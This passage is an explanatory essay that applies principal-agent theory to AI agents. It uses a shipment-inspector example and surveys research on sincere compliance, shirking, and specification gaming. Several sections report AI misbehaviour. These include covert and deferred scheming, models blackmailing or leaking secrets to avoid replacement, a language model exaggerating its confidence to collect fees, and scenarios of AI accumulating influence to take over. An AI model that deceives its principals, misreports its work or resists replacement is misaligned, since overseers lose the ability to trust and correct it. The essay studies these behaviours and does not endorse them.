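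Their proof covers two possible costs and two possible signals, and they cite work by Gorkem Celik in which direct contracting does strictly better under a different information structure. They also cite a hidden-action version by Baliga and Sjöström that is closer to the shipment chain. In that version, the agents have limited liability and can collude, one of them can see the other's effort, and delegation achieves the best result that collusion allows. In the shipment chain, too, the result depends on what an agent can see: it is 600 or 780 depending on whether the orchestrator can see the check.

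### One agent with several principals

An agent can also serve several principals at the same level, as a government department does when the legislature and the president both give it instructions. Economists call this common agency. Each principal may try to steer the agent towards its own goals, and each may leave the monitoring to the others.

Suppose four customers share a container and each has goods worth 250 in it. The check raises the expected value of each customer's goods by 0.3 × 250 = 75, while the inspector's bonus of 100 costs 90 on average. So no customer would pay the bonus alone, although the check is worth 300 to the four together. They need to share the cost, or appoint one customer to deal with the inspector for all of them.

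Conflicting aims cause a different loss. Suppose one company owns the whole load again and deals directly with the inspector, but the trucking firm pays the inspector 20 whenever a truck leaves on time, which is possible only if the inspector skips the check. Checking now costs the inspector 50 in effort and lost pay, so the company's bonus must rise from 100 to 50/0.3 = 166.7. The company nets 750 instead of 810, so a side payment of 20 reduces its net gain by 60. If the company doesn't know about the side payment, it will keep the bonus at 100 and the inspector will stop checking.

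### Nested delegation in wealth management

In a chain of delegation, a principal in the middle also has duties to the principal above. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) applies this structure to a client who hires a wealth manager, who in turn instructs a system of AI agents. The manager is the client's agent and the AI system's principal. The client wants returns, access to cash and security, while the manager also cares about fees and staff time.

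They treat the AI system as an executor with no aims of its own. It does not decide whether to take the job or how hard to work, so the second delegation has no incentive constraint. The manager controls the system through a specification, which states what to maximise, which options are open and what information the system may use. This partly reverses the usual information problem. In the two-party model, the agent has information that the principal wants, whereas here the client and the manager have information that the system needs.

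Kurz and colleagues divide the total loss according to where it arises. They compare the value, under the client's true mandate, of four choices: the best choice with complete information, the best choice given what the client disclosed, the best choice under the specification the manager wrote, and the choice the system actually recommended. The drops in value from each choice to the next are, in order, the disclosure loss, the translation loss and the execution loss. A client who conceals a large tax bill causes a disclosure loss. No system can make up for it without asking, because two clients with different needs look identical if they have disclosed the same things.

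In their simulation, a program optimised perfectly in eight cases, covering an original and a corrected version of a liability for each of four invented clients. When the researchers left out the client's liabilities, two recommendations broke the client's requirement for available cash. When they left out the manager's costs and staffing limits, two recommendations required more supervision than the manager could supply. When they passed on too low a weight for the client's interests, four recommendations changed, although all remained within the rules. As in Williamson's model, all of this loss occurred even though the subordinate did exactly what it had been told.

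The manager's interests affected the results even when the specification was complete. In six of the eight cases, the declared weights led to a more expensive service than the one that was best for the client. This cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264 by the simulation's measure, and brought the manager between €3,062 and €10,381. The weights could also mislead a reader. One mandate gave the client's interests a weight of 0.85, but because the specification measured the two sides' gains on different scales, a euro for the manager counted as much as €1.76 for the client. Kurz and colleagues propose that managers record such concessions so that an independent reviewer can question them.

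They also had a language model carry out the task 32 times under each of three styles of instruction, and it reached the prescribed decision every time. They ran the trials only once, on invented clients. Shared calculators worked out the result of every option, and the software blocked any recommendation that broke the rules or lacked current approval, so the model had little opportunity to make a mistake. Kurz and colleagues class any departure from the specification as an execution error, which they expect testing to find. That expectation is reasonable for a system that makes mistakes, but a system with aims of its own might follow the specification during the tests and depart from it afterwards.

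## Sincere compliance and the ways it fails

Kurz and colleagues could trace each loss in their wealth-management example to a particular step because they assumed the AI system would carry out whatever specification it received. Many models of delegation make a similar assumption about the last agent in the chain. This assumption, sincere compliance, has three parts: the agent tries to do what the principal asked, reads the instruction in good faith, and reports truthfully on what it did.

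Good faith matters because instructions are nearly always incomplete. Sitkoff (2013), writing about fiduciary law, points out that a principal can rarely say in advance what the agent should do in every situation. If the inspector has been told to "check every refrigerated shipment" and finds a door frozen shut, it has to act on its best guess about what the company wants. AI developers face the same difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model that receives conflicting instructions should give priority to the letter and the spirit of those with higher authority.

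None of the three conditions concerns the result. An inspector can meet all three and still pass a warm container if it doesn't know its thermometer has failed or if it follows a garbled order.

### Shirking, sabotage and misleading reports

In *Working, Shirking and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates (1997) study what determines whether American bureaucrats work, shirk or sabotage policy. A shirker wants to save effort and has nothing against a good result, whereas a saboteur wants the result to be bad. The company therefore has to pay a saboteur a larger bonus. A shirking inspector will make the check for a bonus of 100. Suppose another inspector would gain 20 from a spoiled delivery, perhaps because a competitor pays for it. The check makes spoilage 30 percentage points less likely, so this inspector loses an extra 6 on average by making it. That raises the cost of the check from 30 to 36, and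 the necessary bonus to 36/0.3 = 120. On a flat fee, the shirker would leave the container alone, but the saboteur would have a reason to switch off the cooling.

Shirking and sabotage can look the same from outside. *Political Consequences of Bureaucratic Resistance* (Wirsching, Krishnamurthy and Yogev) considers officials who dislike an elected politician. Voters judge politicians partly by the quality of public services, so these officials have an incentive to provide worse service and let the politician take the blame. Like shirkers, they only withhold effort, but they do it to cause harm.

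An agent can also follow the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. An inspector told to open every container could open each door for a second and read nothing. AI researchers call a related problem specification gaming or reward hacking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as exploiting loopholes in a stated objective to get a high score while defeating the designers' intent. This is not always bad faith, because an inspection program rewarded in training only for opening doors may have no information about what the doors were for. Bad faith requires that the agent understood the purpose, or could easily have worked it out, and used the wording to avoid it.

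A report can mislead without containing anything false. If an inspector takes ten temperatures and logs only the nine in the safe range, every entry is true, but the report omits the unsafe reading. Truthful reporting therefore requires the agent not to try to mislead the principal, and checking each entry separately would not detect the omission.

### Conduct that only looks strategic

Honest error, incapacity and misunderstanding can all produce the same bad result as shirking. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a factory robot arm that stops its routine because of a faulty motor. The arm has no autonomy and cannot disobey, but an observer might think it had disobeyed. A machine that misinterprets an instruction can also appear rebellious.

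Strategic non-compliance differs from all of these because it depends on what others can observe and how they will respond. Suppose a container has ten temperature sensors, the company audits two of them, and the inspector knows which two. The inspector reads those two, copies yesterday's figures for the other eight, and writes "checked". If the company told the inspector that it had moved the audit to two other sensors, the inspector would start reading those instead. An inspector that mistakenly thought the order covered only the original two sensors would keep reading those. A sincere inspector that was short of time might also read only two, but it would say so and would probably choose the two most likely to show a fault.

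An agent can also move from one category to another. An inspector with a broken thermometer is merely incapable until it notices the fault. If it keeps logging temperatures after that, it is reporting falsely.

Open refusal breaks only one of the conditions. The inspector doesn't do what the company asked, but it has understood the order and the company knows it has refused. If the company can hire another inspector for the same 30, it loses nothing. If it can't, it keeps the 30 and nets 600 on average instead of 870. If the inspector instead takes the 30 and writes "checked" without checking, the company nets 570 on average and has no reason to look for a replacement.

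Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, treats open refusal and hidden underperformance differently. According to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping. It should not deliberately do worse work while implying that this is its best. Mowshowitz thinks this is a good rule for people too. An open refusal can still be self-interested, as when a worker refuses in order to negotiate higher pay, but the principal can at least respond to it.

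### Disobeying for the principal's sake

Sometimes an agent serves the principal better by departing from the order. Mirsky's main example is the guide dog, which learns to refuse a command to walk forward when a car is coming. She and Peter Stone developed a five-step model of how a machine might do the same. The agent keeps track of a standing objective, such as the handler's safety. It works out the handler's immediate objective, and then how the handler plans to achieve it. It checks whether the plan is consistent with both objectives. If not, it mediates, which can mean proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or, when necessary, overriding the command.

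Suppose the company orders the inspector to open each container and read the temperature inside. On a very hot day, the inspector finds a container whose cooling unit has just failed. The company's standing objective is sound food, and its immediate objective is a temperature reading, which it evidently expects the inspector to get by opening the door. Opening the door would let out the remaining cold air, so the inspector leaves it shut, has the container connected to a working unit, and reports what it did and why.

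Whether this counts as disobedience depends on what the company meant. If the company wanted readings only to protect the food, the inspector has arguably complied, because the order, interpreted in good faith, includes an exception for cases like this. If a food-safety rule requires the company to open every door regardless, the inspector has disobeyed, though perhaps justifiably. The report matters in either case, because an inspector that saved the load and wrote "opened and checked as ordered" would have acted well but reported falsely, and the company would issue the same bad order the next day.

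| What the inspector does | Tries to do the task? | Reads the order in good faith? | Reports truthfully? | Type of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the check and writes "checked" | no | yes | no | shirking, false report |
| Switches off the cooling and writes "checked" | no | yes | no | sabotage, false report |
| Opens each door for a second and writes "opened" | no | no | only literally | obeying the letter against the purpose |
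| Reads only the audited sensors and writes "checked" | in part | yes | no | shirking, false report |
| Relies on a thermometer it doesn't know is broken | yes | yes | yes | honest error |
| Checks the wrong containers after a garbled order | yes | yes | yes | misunderstanding |
| Refuses and says so | no | yes | yes | open refusal |
| Leaves a door shut to save the load and says so | by other means | yes | yes | justified disobedience |

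The scope of justified disobedience is easily overstated. At the lowest level of Mirsky's autonomy scale at which an agent can disobey, a grammar checker may correct text proactively, but the user still decides whether to accept the correction. Yet her example of disobedience at that level is a checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This takes the decision away from the user, who may have had a reason for the wording. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's capacity to disobey to make it override its own safeguards, and that a beneficial override can still reduce trust if it contradicts human intuition. An agent that is shirking could also use justified disobedience as an excuse, claiming that it left the door closed because "opening the door might have harmed the food".

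### Which orders an agent accepts

Whether an agent complies sincerely with an order matters only if the agent finds the order acceptable. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) distinguished employment from a sales contract, in which the parties agree beforehand on what the seller will provide. In employment, the boss chooses the worker's tasks later, and the worker complies if the choice falls within the worker's "area of acceptance". The inspector's area might include any order about containers but exclude an order to drive the truck.

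Simon wrote that a worker accepts authority when the boss's decision determines the worker's behaviour. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider this too absolute in light of Williamson's later work on control loss. Simon's definition also fails to separate accepting an order from carrying it out. An agent can do the first without the second, as when an inspector writes "checked" without checking but never challenges the company's right to order the check.

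Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority. He had also noticed "how generally orders are disobeyed" in even the best organisations, as Walsh and Brady (2019) recount in *Chester Barnard revisited*. He explained why work still got done partly by describing a "zone of indifference", a range of orders that people carry out without questioning the authority behind them. He advised executives to explain any order that might seem contrary to the organisation's main purpose, because people would otherwise tend to ignore it or carry it out badly.

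Barnard later called his emphasis on authority "the great weakness" of the book. Running a wartime welfare organisation had persuaded him that large organisations depend on responsibility, by which he meant moral commitment, and that someone without it can always "give you the runaround". *Barnard's Regret* develops this idea by basing obedience on ethical acceptance instead of self-interested indifference. An indifferent inspector can be relied on to make the check only if it hardly notices the cost of 30, whereas a committed inspector would make the check even if it did notice the cost.

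A wide zone of indifference can also cause harm. Tomašev and colleagues apply Barnard's term to AI agents. They argue that an agent's zone currently depends on safety filters and system instructions, so a model complies with any request that does not trigger a hard violation. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes a boundary of this kind, under which a model should obey users and developers except in specified categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Tomašev and colleagues worry that when one such agent instructs another, which instructs a third, each may act as an "unthinking router" and quickly pass a slight mismatch with the original intent, or a harm that depends on context, down the chain.

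Suppose the orchestrator has an order to save time and tells the inspector to use a quick check. The quick check is adequate for frozen vegetables but not for fish, and today's load is fish. If the inspector knows this and runs the quick check anyway, it has not read the order in good faith. If it doesn't know the check is inadequate for fish, it has complied sincerely, and unsafe fish is shipped even though nobody in the chain has cheated.

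As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction". An agent should be able to recognise when a request breaks no safety rule but is ambiguous enough in context that it should challenge the request or ask a human. They note that AI agents may be reluctant to do this because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever gives the instruction. An agent that queries every request also takes up the time that delegation was meant to save.

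### Teams without conflict

Theorists often assume sincerity in order to study something else. The clearest case is the theory of teams. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group whose members share beliefs as well as interests. Team theorists study who should decide what, who should know what, and which decision rules work best under those arrangements. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) presented the team as a particularly simple form of organisation and a first step in a task too large to complete at once.

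Shared beliefs matter as much here as shared interests. An inspector that wanted only what was best for the company, but believed that checking hardly affected the food, might skip the check out of loyalty, thinking it a waste. The company could correct the inspector if it admitted this. But the inspector might instead write "checked" to avoid an argument, deceiving the company despite sharing its interests.

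In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) noted that team problems contain no incentive problem because the members have no conflict of interest, and asked how the head of a conglomerate could pay its managers so that they would behave like a team. For example, suppose two depots want the company's one spare refrigerated truck, which would add 50 to the first depot's profit and 80 to the second's. If each manager's pay depends only on their own depot's profit, both will exaggerate how much the truck would add. Suppose instead that each manager's pay rises with their own depot's actual profit plus whatever profit the other manager has reported. The first manager could still win the truck by exaggerating and be credited with 50, but would be credited with 80 for telling the truth and letting the truck go to the second depot.

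The managers now report honestly although neither cares about the company, but the scheme fails if they collude. If the second manager reports 200 instead of 80, the first manager's credit rises by 120 at no cost to the second, and the two can share the gain.

### Honesty as a result of incentives

Economists who study conflicts of interest also write models in which everyone is honest and obedient. They rely on the revelation principle, which Myerson (2007) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, using an imaginary mediator. Everyone confidentially tells the mediator what they know, and the mediator confidentially recommends an action to each of them. A plan is incentive compatible if nobody can gain by lying to the mediator or ignoring its recommendation, as long as the others are honest and obedient. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium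 of rational behaviour, under any set of rules, is equivalent to some incentive-compatible plan.

The proof starts with a set of rules under which people lie and disobey in equilibrium. The mediator collects everyone's true information and works out the lies they would have told. It then works out what the rules would have prescribed in response to those lies and what each person would actually have done, and recommends those actions. Nobody can gain by deceiving or disobeying the mediator, because anyone who could would also have gained by changing their own strategy under the original rules, which is impossible in equilibrium.

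So the honest plan produces the same outcome as the lying would have. In the earlier example, built-in probes reduce the cost of checking a container from 30 to 10. If only the inspector knows which containers have probes, and the company pays 30 for any container the inspector calls difficult, the inspector will call them all difficult. In the equivalent honest plan, the company asks about the probe and pays 30 whatever the answer. The inspector has no reason to lie, and the company is no better off. If an inspector on a flat fee would skip the check, then under the equivalent plan the company tells it to skip the check, and it obeys. An agent in such a model may therefore obey only because the principal has stopped asking for anything it would refuse to do.

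Getting people to be honest can also mean giving up some of the gains from cooperation. In one of Myerson's examples, an object is worth either 0 or 80 to its seller and either 20 or 100 to a buyer. Each value is equally likely, and each party knows only their own. A mediator who always set the price halfway between the reported values would tempt them to lie. A seller with a value of 0 would gain 30 on average by admitting it and 45 by claiming a value of 80. Among plans that treat the two alike and keep both honest, even the one that allows the most trade must randomly block mutually beneficial trades, which happens one time in twelve. This plan also requires the mediator to keep the reports confidential. If a seller with a value of 0 first learned that the buyer's value was 100, the seller would gain about 67 by lying and only 50 by telling the truth.

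Several of the principle's further conditions are doubtful in a chain of delegation. Mookherjee lists three: the principal can commit to a comprehensive contract, communicating and handling complexity take no resources, and agents do not collude. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) call commitment the key and add that the principle fails when the parties can renegotiate. In the probes, for example, once the inspector has admitted that a container is easy to check, the company would like to pay 10 instead of the promised 30, and an inspector that expects this will not admit it. Myerson's mediator must also be trustworthy, but in the shipment chain, messages pass through the orchestrator, which has its own interests.

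Honesty and obedience may also be only one equilibrium among several. Suppose two inspectors each check half of a container, and the chance of sound food rises from 0.6 to 0.9 only if both do so. Checking costs each inspector 30, and each receives a bonus of 100 if the food is sound. If each expects the other to check, checking is a best response. If each expects the other to skip, checking costs 30 without raising the chance of sound food, so both skip. Glover discusses making obedience a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other agents do, as one way to deal with such unwanted coordination. In this example, no bonus for sound food could achieve that, so the company would need separate evidence about each inspector.

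The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for the prize that Myerson shared, says that these direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions. Researchers find the best honest plan first because the mathematics is easier, then translate it into something more realistic. Such a model does not show that real subordinates are honest, or that they would stay honest if the incentives changed.

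### When an order stands in for the act

Accounts of responsibility often assume sincerity without either of these justifications. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes an ideal form of delegation in which a machine merely carries out a person's will. Under that ideal, the person keeps full moral and causal responsibility for what both of them do, and ordering a check is equivalent to performing it.

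Loi and Spielkamp think the ideal rarely holds in practice, but most of their reasons concern the people involved. In one example, a personnel officer relies on software that rates job applicants because her managers encourage it, she has little time, and nobody has trained her in its limitations. The software has not departed from any instruction. Another example comes closer to strategic non-compliance: a woman uses a social network to keep up with friends, but its designers built it to maximise her screen time. The network, as her delegate, serves their goal, and the verdict about who is responsible for its effects would change if her choice to use it were treated as a choice of those effects.

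### How often the assumption has to be true

There is a good case for studying sincere agents first. Coordination is hard enough to understand without conflict, and in a model with both, it can be difficult to tell whether a failure came from poor coordination or from conflict. For disobedient machines, Mirsky likewise recommends first assuming that the machine and its human teammates have fully aligned objectives and studying settings such as guide robots, before moving on to areas such as law enforcement.

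The assumption that agents act only out of self-interest is an idealisation too. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, objected that economists who explain organisations only through agency, opportunism and similar concepts leave out authority, coordination and identification, the tendency of people to adopt their organisation's goals as their own. He thought large organisations were often highly effective even though the profit motive reaches most of their members only indirectly. Akerlof and Kranton (2005) describe how the US military academy at West Point changes cadets' idea of who they are, so that cadets feel bad about themselves if they fall short of the ideals of an officer. Akerlof and Kranton regard such a change as the ideal motivator where effort is hard to observe or reward, which is also where bonuses work worst. A reviewer of Brehm and Gates's book found its portrayal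 of bureaucrats as committed and hard-working refreshing. Evidence about AI agents, rather than army officers, is needed to establish whether anything in their training has the same effect as identification.

Relying on sincerity makes sense only if it is common enough to beat the alternatives. Suppose the company pays the inspector a flat fee of 30, and the inspector is sincere with probability *p*. The company nets 870 if the inspector is sincere and 570 if the inspector is strategic, for an average of 570 + 300*p*. With the bonus of 100, it nets 810 from either kind of inspector. The flat fee is therefore better if *p* is above 0.8, and below that the company should pay for results.

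If the company can confirm each check at a cost of *v* and pay only for checks that took place, it nets 870 − *v*. This is better than trust when *v* is less than 300(1 − *p*), which is 15 when *p* is 0.95. The cost of verification varies greatly between tasks. Tomašev and colleagues write that a delegator can check a mathematical proof or formally verified code without trusting whoever produced it, while open-ended research needs either a trusted delegate or expensive oversight. They also want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions. If the company discovers a skipped check before the truck leaves, it loses little, because the inspector can still do the check.

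A chain requires more sincerity from each agent. If the company pays the orchestrator 10 and the inspector 30 as flat fees, it nets 860 if both are sincere and 560 otherwise. If it pays both of them bonuses directly, it nets 780. Flat fees therefore do better only if the probability that both agents are sincere is above about 0.73. If the two are independent and equally reliable, each must be sincere with a probability of about 0.86. Two copies of the same AI model would probably not be independent, and might well be sincere or insincere together. In that case 0.73 would be enough for each, but a company that misjudged one copy would have misjudged the other too.

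It is therefore safe to assume that the agent is sincere when it shares the principal's interests and beliefs, when its work is easy to check, or when its incentives already make obedience the best choice. The assumption is also safe for questions that strategy hardly affects, such as how much of an order survives a series of retellings. But it cannot help a company decide whether to pay for monitoring, because if *p* is 1, there is nothing to find and monitoring is always a waste. The company also cannot estimate *p* from the inspection log and would have to reopen some containers without warning.

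## Whether autonomous systems behave as strategic subordinates

The company's choice between a flat fee and a bonus depended on *p*, the probability that the inspector is sincere. Before anyone can estimate *p* for an AI agent, they have to settle whether the agent has aims of its own. Economic theory assumes that the parties it describes do, but it isn't obvious that a program does.

Rauba and colleagues argue that the theory fits AI agents well because an AI agent acts on an objective, that objective can differ from the principal's, and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. When all three conditions hold, an agent will sometimes serve its own objective better by withholding or distorting information, and the principal will suffer an agency loss. They apply the argument both to people who use AI agents and to AI agents that supervise others, as the orchestrator supervises the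 inspector.

AI researchers call the covert pursuit of unwanted goals "scheming", and Rauba and colleagues think some of the vocabulary around it duplicates terms from economics. They equate "covert subversion", in which a system already works against its principal and hides this, with hidden action. An inspector that skips checks is an example. They equate "deferred subversion", in which a system behaves well until it has gained trust and authority, with hidden information about the agent's type. An example is an inspector that checks faithfully until the company stops auditing. Economists distinguish the two by whether the agent hides something before or after it signs the contract. An AI agent does not sign a contract, so Rauba and colleagues suggest treating its public release as the equivalent moment.

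### Testing the three premises

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. An inspection program easily meets this standard. The economic model requires more, because it predicts that an agent will change its conduct when its incentives change. Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption of rationality as more natural for AI agents than for people, because developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise an objective. But training leaves a program with whatever habits scored well, and the program may not work out its best option each time. An inspection program that learned to give quick answers might skip readings regardless of what the company pays or audits. Only experiments can show whether a given AI agent responds to incentives.

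AI differs from the usual economic case on the second premise, because economists take the agent's goals as given and ask how to work around them, whereas AI developers try to choose the goals. Korinek and Balwit list three ways this can fail: the principal may not know what it wants, the principal may convey its goals badly, or the agent may turn the right goals into the wrong actions. They also think the economic and AI problems are more alike than they look, since parents and military leaders try to shape other people's goals, and programmers often have to work around a system they can't fully change.

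Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a flawed objective to an incomplete contract. Contracts between people rarely specify the intended behaviour in every contingency, and perhaps never can. A developer has the same difficulty. If it trains the inspector by rewarding completed log entries, the resulting program may aim to complete log entries. Its goal then differs from the company's, even if the program has no self-interest.

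Rauba and colleagues also make the stronger claim that AI agents acquire goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. They cite experiments in which models from every tested developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The experimenters deliberately created those conflicts, and Anthropic says it has since made substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in the original blackmail tests. The premise depends only on the weaker claim about flawed objectives, which is much easier to accept.

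An AI agent has its own instructions, tools and intermediate results, which its principal may not see. It may also leave a written record of its reasoning, but this does not always match what determined its decision. A supervising model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it cannot read everything its subordinates have read. Even if it could, doing so would leave little reason to delegate.

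However, the principal of an AI agent can do some things that no employer can. It can store every step the agent took, rerun the agent from the middle of a task with one fact changed, or question a copy of it. Most of these options are available only to the firm that provides the model. The food company rents the inspector and may see only the log, so the third premise is more accurate for the customer than for the provider.

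### Interests, pay and punishment

Even if AI agents have objectives, it is unclear what would count as paying or punishing one. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that institutions trust human operators partly because a bad decision can damage the operator's future. An AI system has no career to protect, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can change the system or shut it down after a failure, but this does not give the system a reason to act differently beforehand. The ability to predict consequences does not give it a reason either. A program may predict that loosening a tolerance will hide a fault in a simulation, and loosen it anyway because finishing the job earns a high score.

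DeBardeleben considers whether developers could solve this by giving AI systems a strong interest in their own survival. Such a system might respond to threats, but it might also resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority.

This is a good argument against taking the bonus of 100 literally. But the formal theory requires only that the agent rank its options, and training rewards can serve some of the purposes that pay serves for a person. If the training reward is the contract, two of the three conditions from the basic model disappear. There is no participation constraint, because the program cannot turn down the job for a better offer. There is no limited liability either, because a developer can score a skipped check at −60 or −6,000 without anyone having to pay that amount. The inspector's surplus of 60 disappears too, since it existed only because the inspector's pay couldn't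 fall below zero.

The incentive constraint remains, and the developer must still find something to reward that tracks what it wants. The parts of the theory about poor measures, neglected tasks and manipulation therefore apply to AI agents much better than the parts about wages and risk. The timing also differs. An employer can raise a bonus and expect a response the next day, but a company that promises a bonus to an already trained system depends on how training has shaped the system's response to such promises.

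Rauba and colleagues point to another kind of remedy: restricting what the agent can do. For example, requiring a temperature curve with every log entry makes entries harder to falsify, whether or not the program has desires.

### Agency theory and fears of takeover

Agency theory has entered the debate about whether AI systems might take control from people because agents that earn a surplus can accumulate wealth and influence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which automated systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, instead of what people want. In his scenario, systems that seek influence gain it gradually, and people eventually lose control.

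Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objects that this amounts to predicting enormous agency losses, which the economic literature does not support. He expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so that people with more capable agents lose more but also gain more. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when, for example, more is hidden, results are noisier, agents are harder to replace or agents can coordinate more easily, but have not found that they get worse when agents are smarter. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and usually predict modest losses. As an illustration, Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be better off with stupid advisers.

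However, Christiano's scenario may not require unusually large agency losses. AI agents could earn ordinary surpluses for years, buy influence with them, and then use that influence against people. Economists can use agency theory to estimate the surplus, but the theory doesn't cover what an agent later does with it. If an employer slightly overpays a guard, who buys a gun with the extra money and shoots the employer, the agency loss is still only the small overpayment.

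The theory is even less informative about AI systems that do harm in ways nobody had thought of. Most models exclude this danger by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carroll's theorem allows for unknown actions, but its guarantee covers only the value of the delivery, and an inspector that damaged the warehouse could cost the company far more than the delivery is worth.

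Hanson's monarch also lives in a kingdom with courts, rival advisers and guards. The modest losses in economic models depend on someone who can enforce the contract, and very few of those models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent. If AI systems became too powerful for courts or rivals to restrain, most of the literature would not apply. Hanson could reply that people would stop using agents they couldn't hold to an agreement, which is plausible if they notice the problem in time.

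Two factors on Hanson's list have opposite implications for AI. Programs are easy to copy, so AI agents are easy to replace, and competition between them should reduce their surplus. But copies of one model may also find it easier to coordinate than unrelated agents would. Agency theory therefore does little to confirm or dispel fears of takeover, because its results change too much with the assumptions. In the three-tier example, the company's net gain fell from 780 to 600 because the orchestrator could no longer see the check.

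In a comment on Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson reported early experimental evidence from 2023. Agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. At least in that task, the more capable model behaved less like the strategic agent of economic theory.

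### The provider's commercial incentive

An AI agent is usually also a company's product, and that company has interests in the ordinary sense, since it can earn money, lose customers and pay damages. The food company's real agent may therefore be the provider of the inspection program. The program could work exactly as its provider designed it and still give the food company less than it paid for.

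Many providers charge by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that this rewards long answers and needless reasoning. It also gives the provider a reason to run a cheaper model than the customer expects. The customer does not see which model did the work or how much effort went into it, so there are two hidden actions.

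They study a contract that pays the provider a share *α* of the value of the result instead. A model that uses *x* tokens produces work of quality

*q* = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

where *M* is the best the model can do and *k* is how quickly it gets there. Early tokens improve the answer a great deal and later ones hardly at all. Each token costs the provider *c*, measured against the value of a point of quality to the customer. The provider keeps adding tokens until one more would cost as much as it earns:

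*αMk*e^(−*kx*) = *c*

The provider therefore does no work unless its share *α* exceeds *τ* = *c*/(*Mk*). Above this threshold, it delivers quality *M*(1 − *τ*/*α*).

Suppose a cheap model can reach an accuracy of at most 60 per cent, with *τ* = 0.01, and a better model can reach 90 per cent, with *τ* = 0.04. At a share of 20 per cent, the provider earns 9.6 from the cheap model and 8.6 from the better one, so it uses the cheap one without telling the customer. It switches to the better model when its share reaches about 26 per cent, which raises accuracy from 58 to 76 per cent and the customer's net gain from about 43 to 56. The customer should therefore pay 26 per cent. If it could verify which model was running, it would pay only 20 per cent and net 57.6.

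In this example, a customer that bargains the provider down from 26 to 25 per cent loses far more than it saves, and the provider does not have to announce the change. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to six pairs of openly available models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. They then let simple learning programs play the customer and the provider, and both settled close to the contracts and choices that the fitted model predicted.

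The contract works only if the customer can measure quality. That is easy for a mathematics question with a known answer, but the food company sees only whether the shipment spoiled, which is a much cruder measure. Sreenivas and Larson also assume that the customer knows the provider's costs.

### Why honest confidence reports unravel

A customer might avoid some of these problems by asking the agent how likely it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens when the agent earns a fee for every task it receives, whether or not it succeeds.

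Suppose a completed repair is worth 100 to the food company. The company can do the repair itself at a cost of 50, or pay an AI agent 10 to attempt it. Delegating is worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is at least 0.6. The agent knows whether the repair is easy or hard, and its chance of success is 0.9 for easy repairs and 0.2 for hard ones. An honest agent reports high confidence only for easy repairs, and the company delegates only those.

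Even easy repairs fail one time in ten, so a company that believes all agents report honestly will treat every failure after a confident report as bad luck. An agent with a hard repair can then claim to be confident, collect the fee and lose no trust if the repair fails, so honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium.

Confident reports may still be informative. Suppose that half of all repairs are easy and that dishonest agents always claim to be confident. The company should still delegate after a confident report if at least a quarter of agents are honest, because the average chance of success is then at least 0.6. Concern for reputation also limits lying. In the two-period version of the game, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure always exaggerates. An agent that would lose the customer's trust after one failure, and that values future fees enough, exaggerates only some of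 the time. It never stops completely, because if it did, the customer would forgive every failure and exaggeration would again go unpunished.

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. When its own payoff estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95 per cent of the time. It exaggerated less than the theory predicted, partly because it underestimated how readily the customer would delegate. Where the theory predicts that agents will always exaggerate, the model did so about 72 per cent of the time.

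The researchers also gave the model real mathematics questions without telling it its chance of success. When they simply asked for its confidence, it averaged 82 per cent, while its accuracy was 73 per cent. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from about 10 points to 19. The model's confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. It was 29 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones when the researchers simply asked, but only 14 points higher in the game.

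The researchers calculate that, with the reporting pattern in the first experiment, a customer who took reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss would remain even if the customer understood how the agent exaggerated, because the reports no longer contain the information to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

This is good evidence that a language model can act like an economic agent when a game supplies the incentive. It doesn't show that fees motivate the model outside the game. Arghal and colleagues note that nobody has to build in such a motive deliberately, since training on human approval can produce flattery and manipulation.

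### Non-compliance in simulated work

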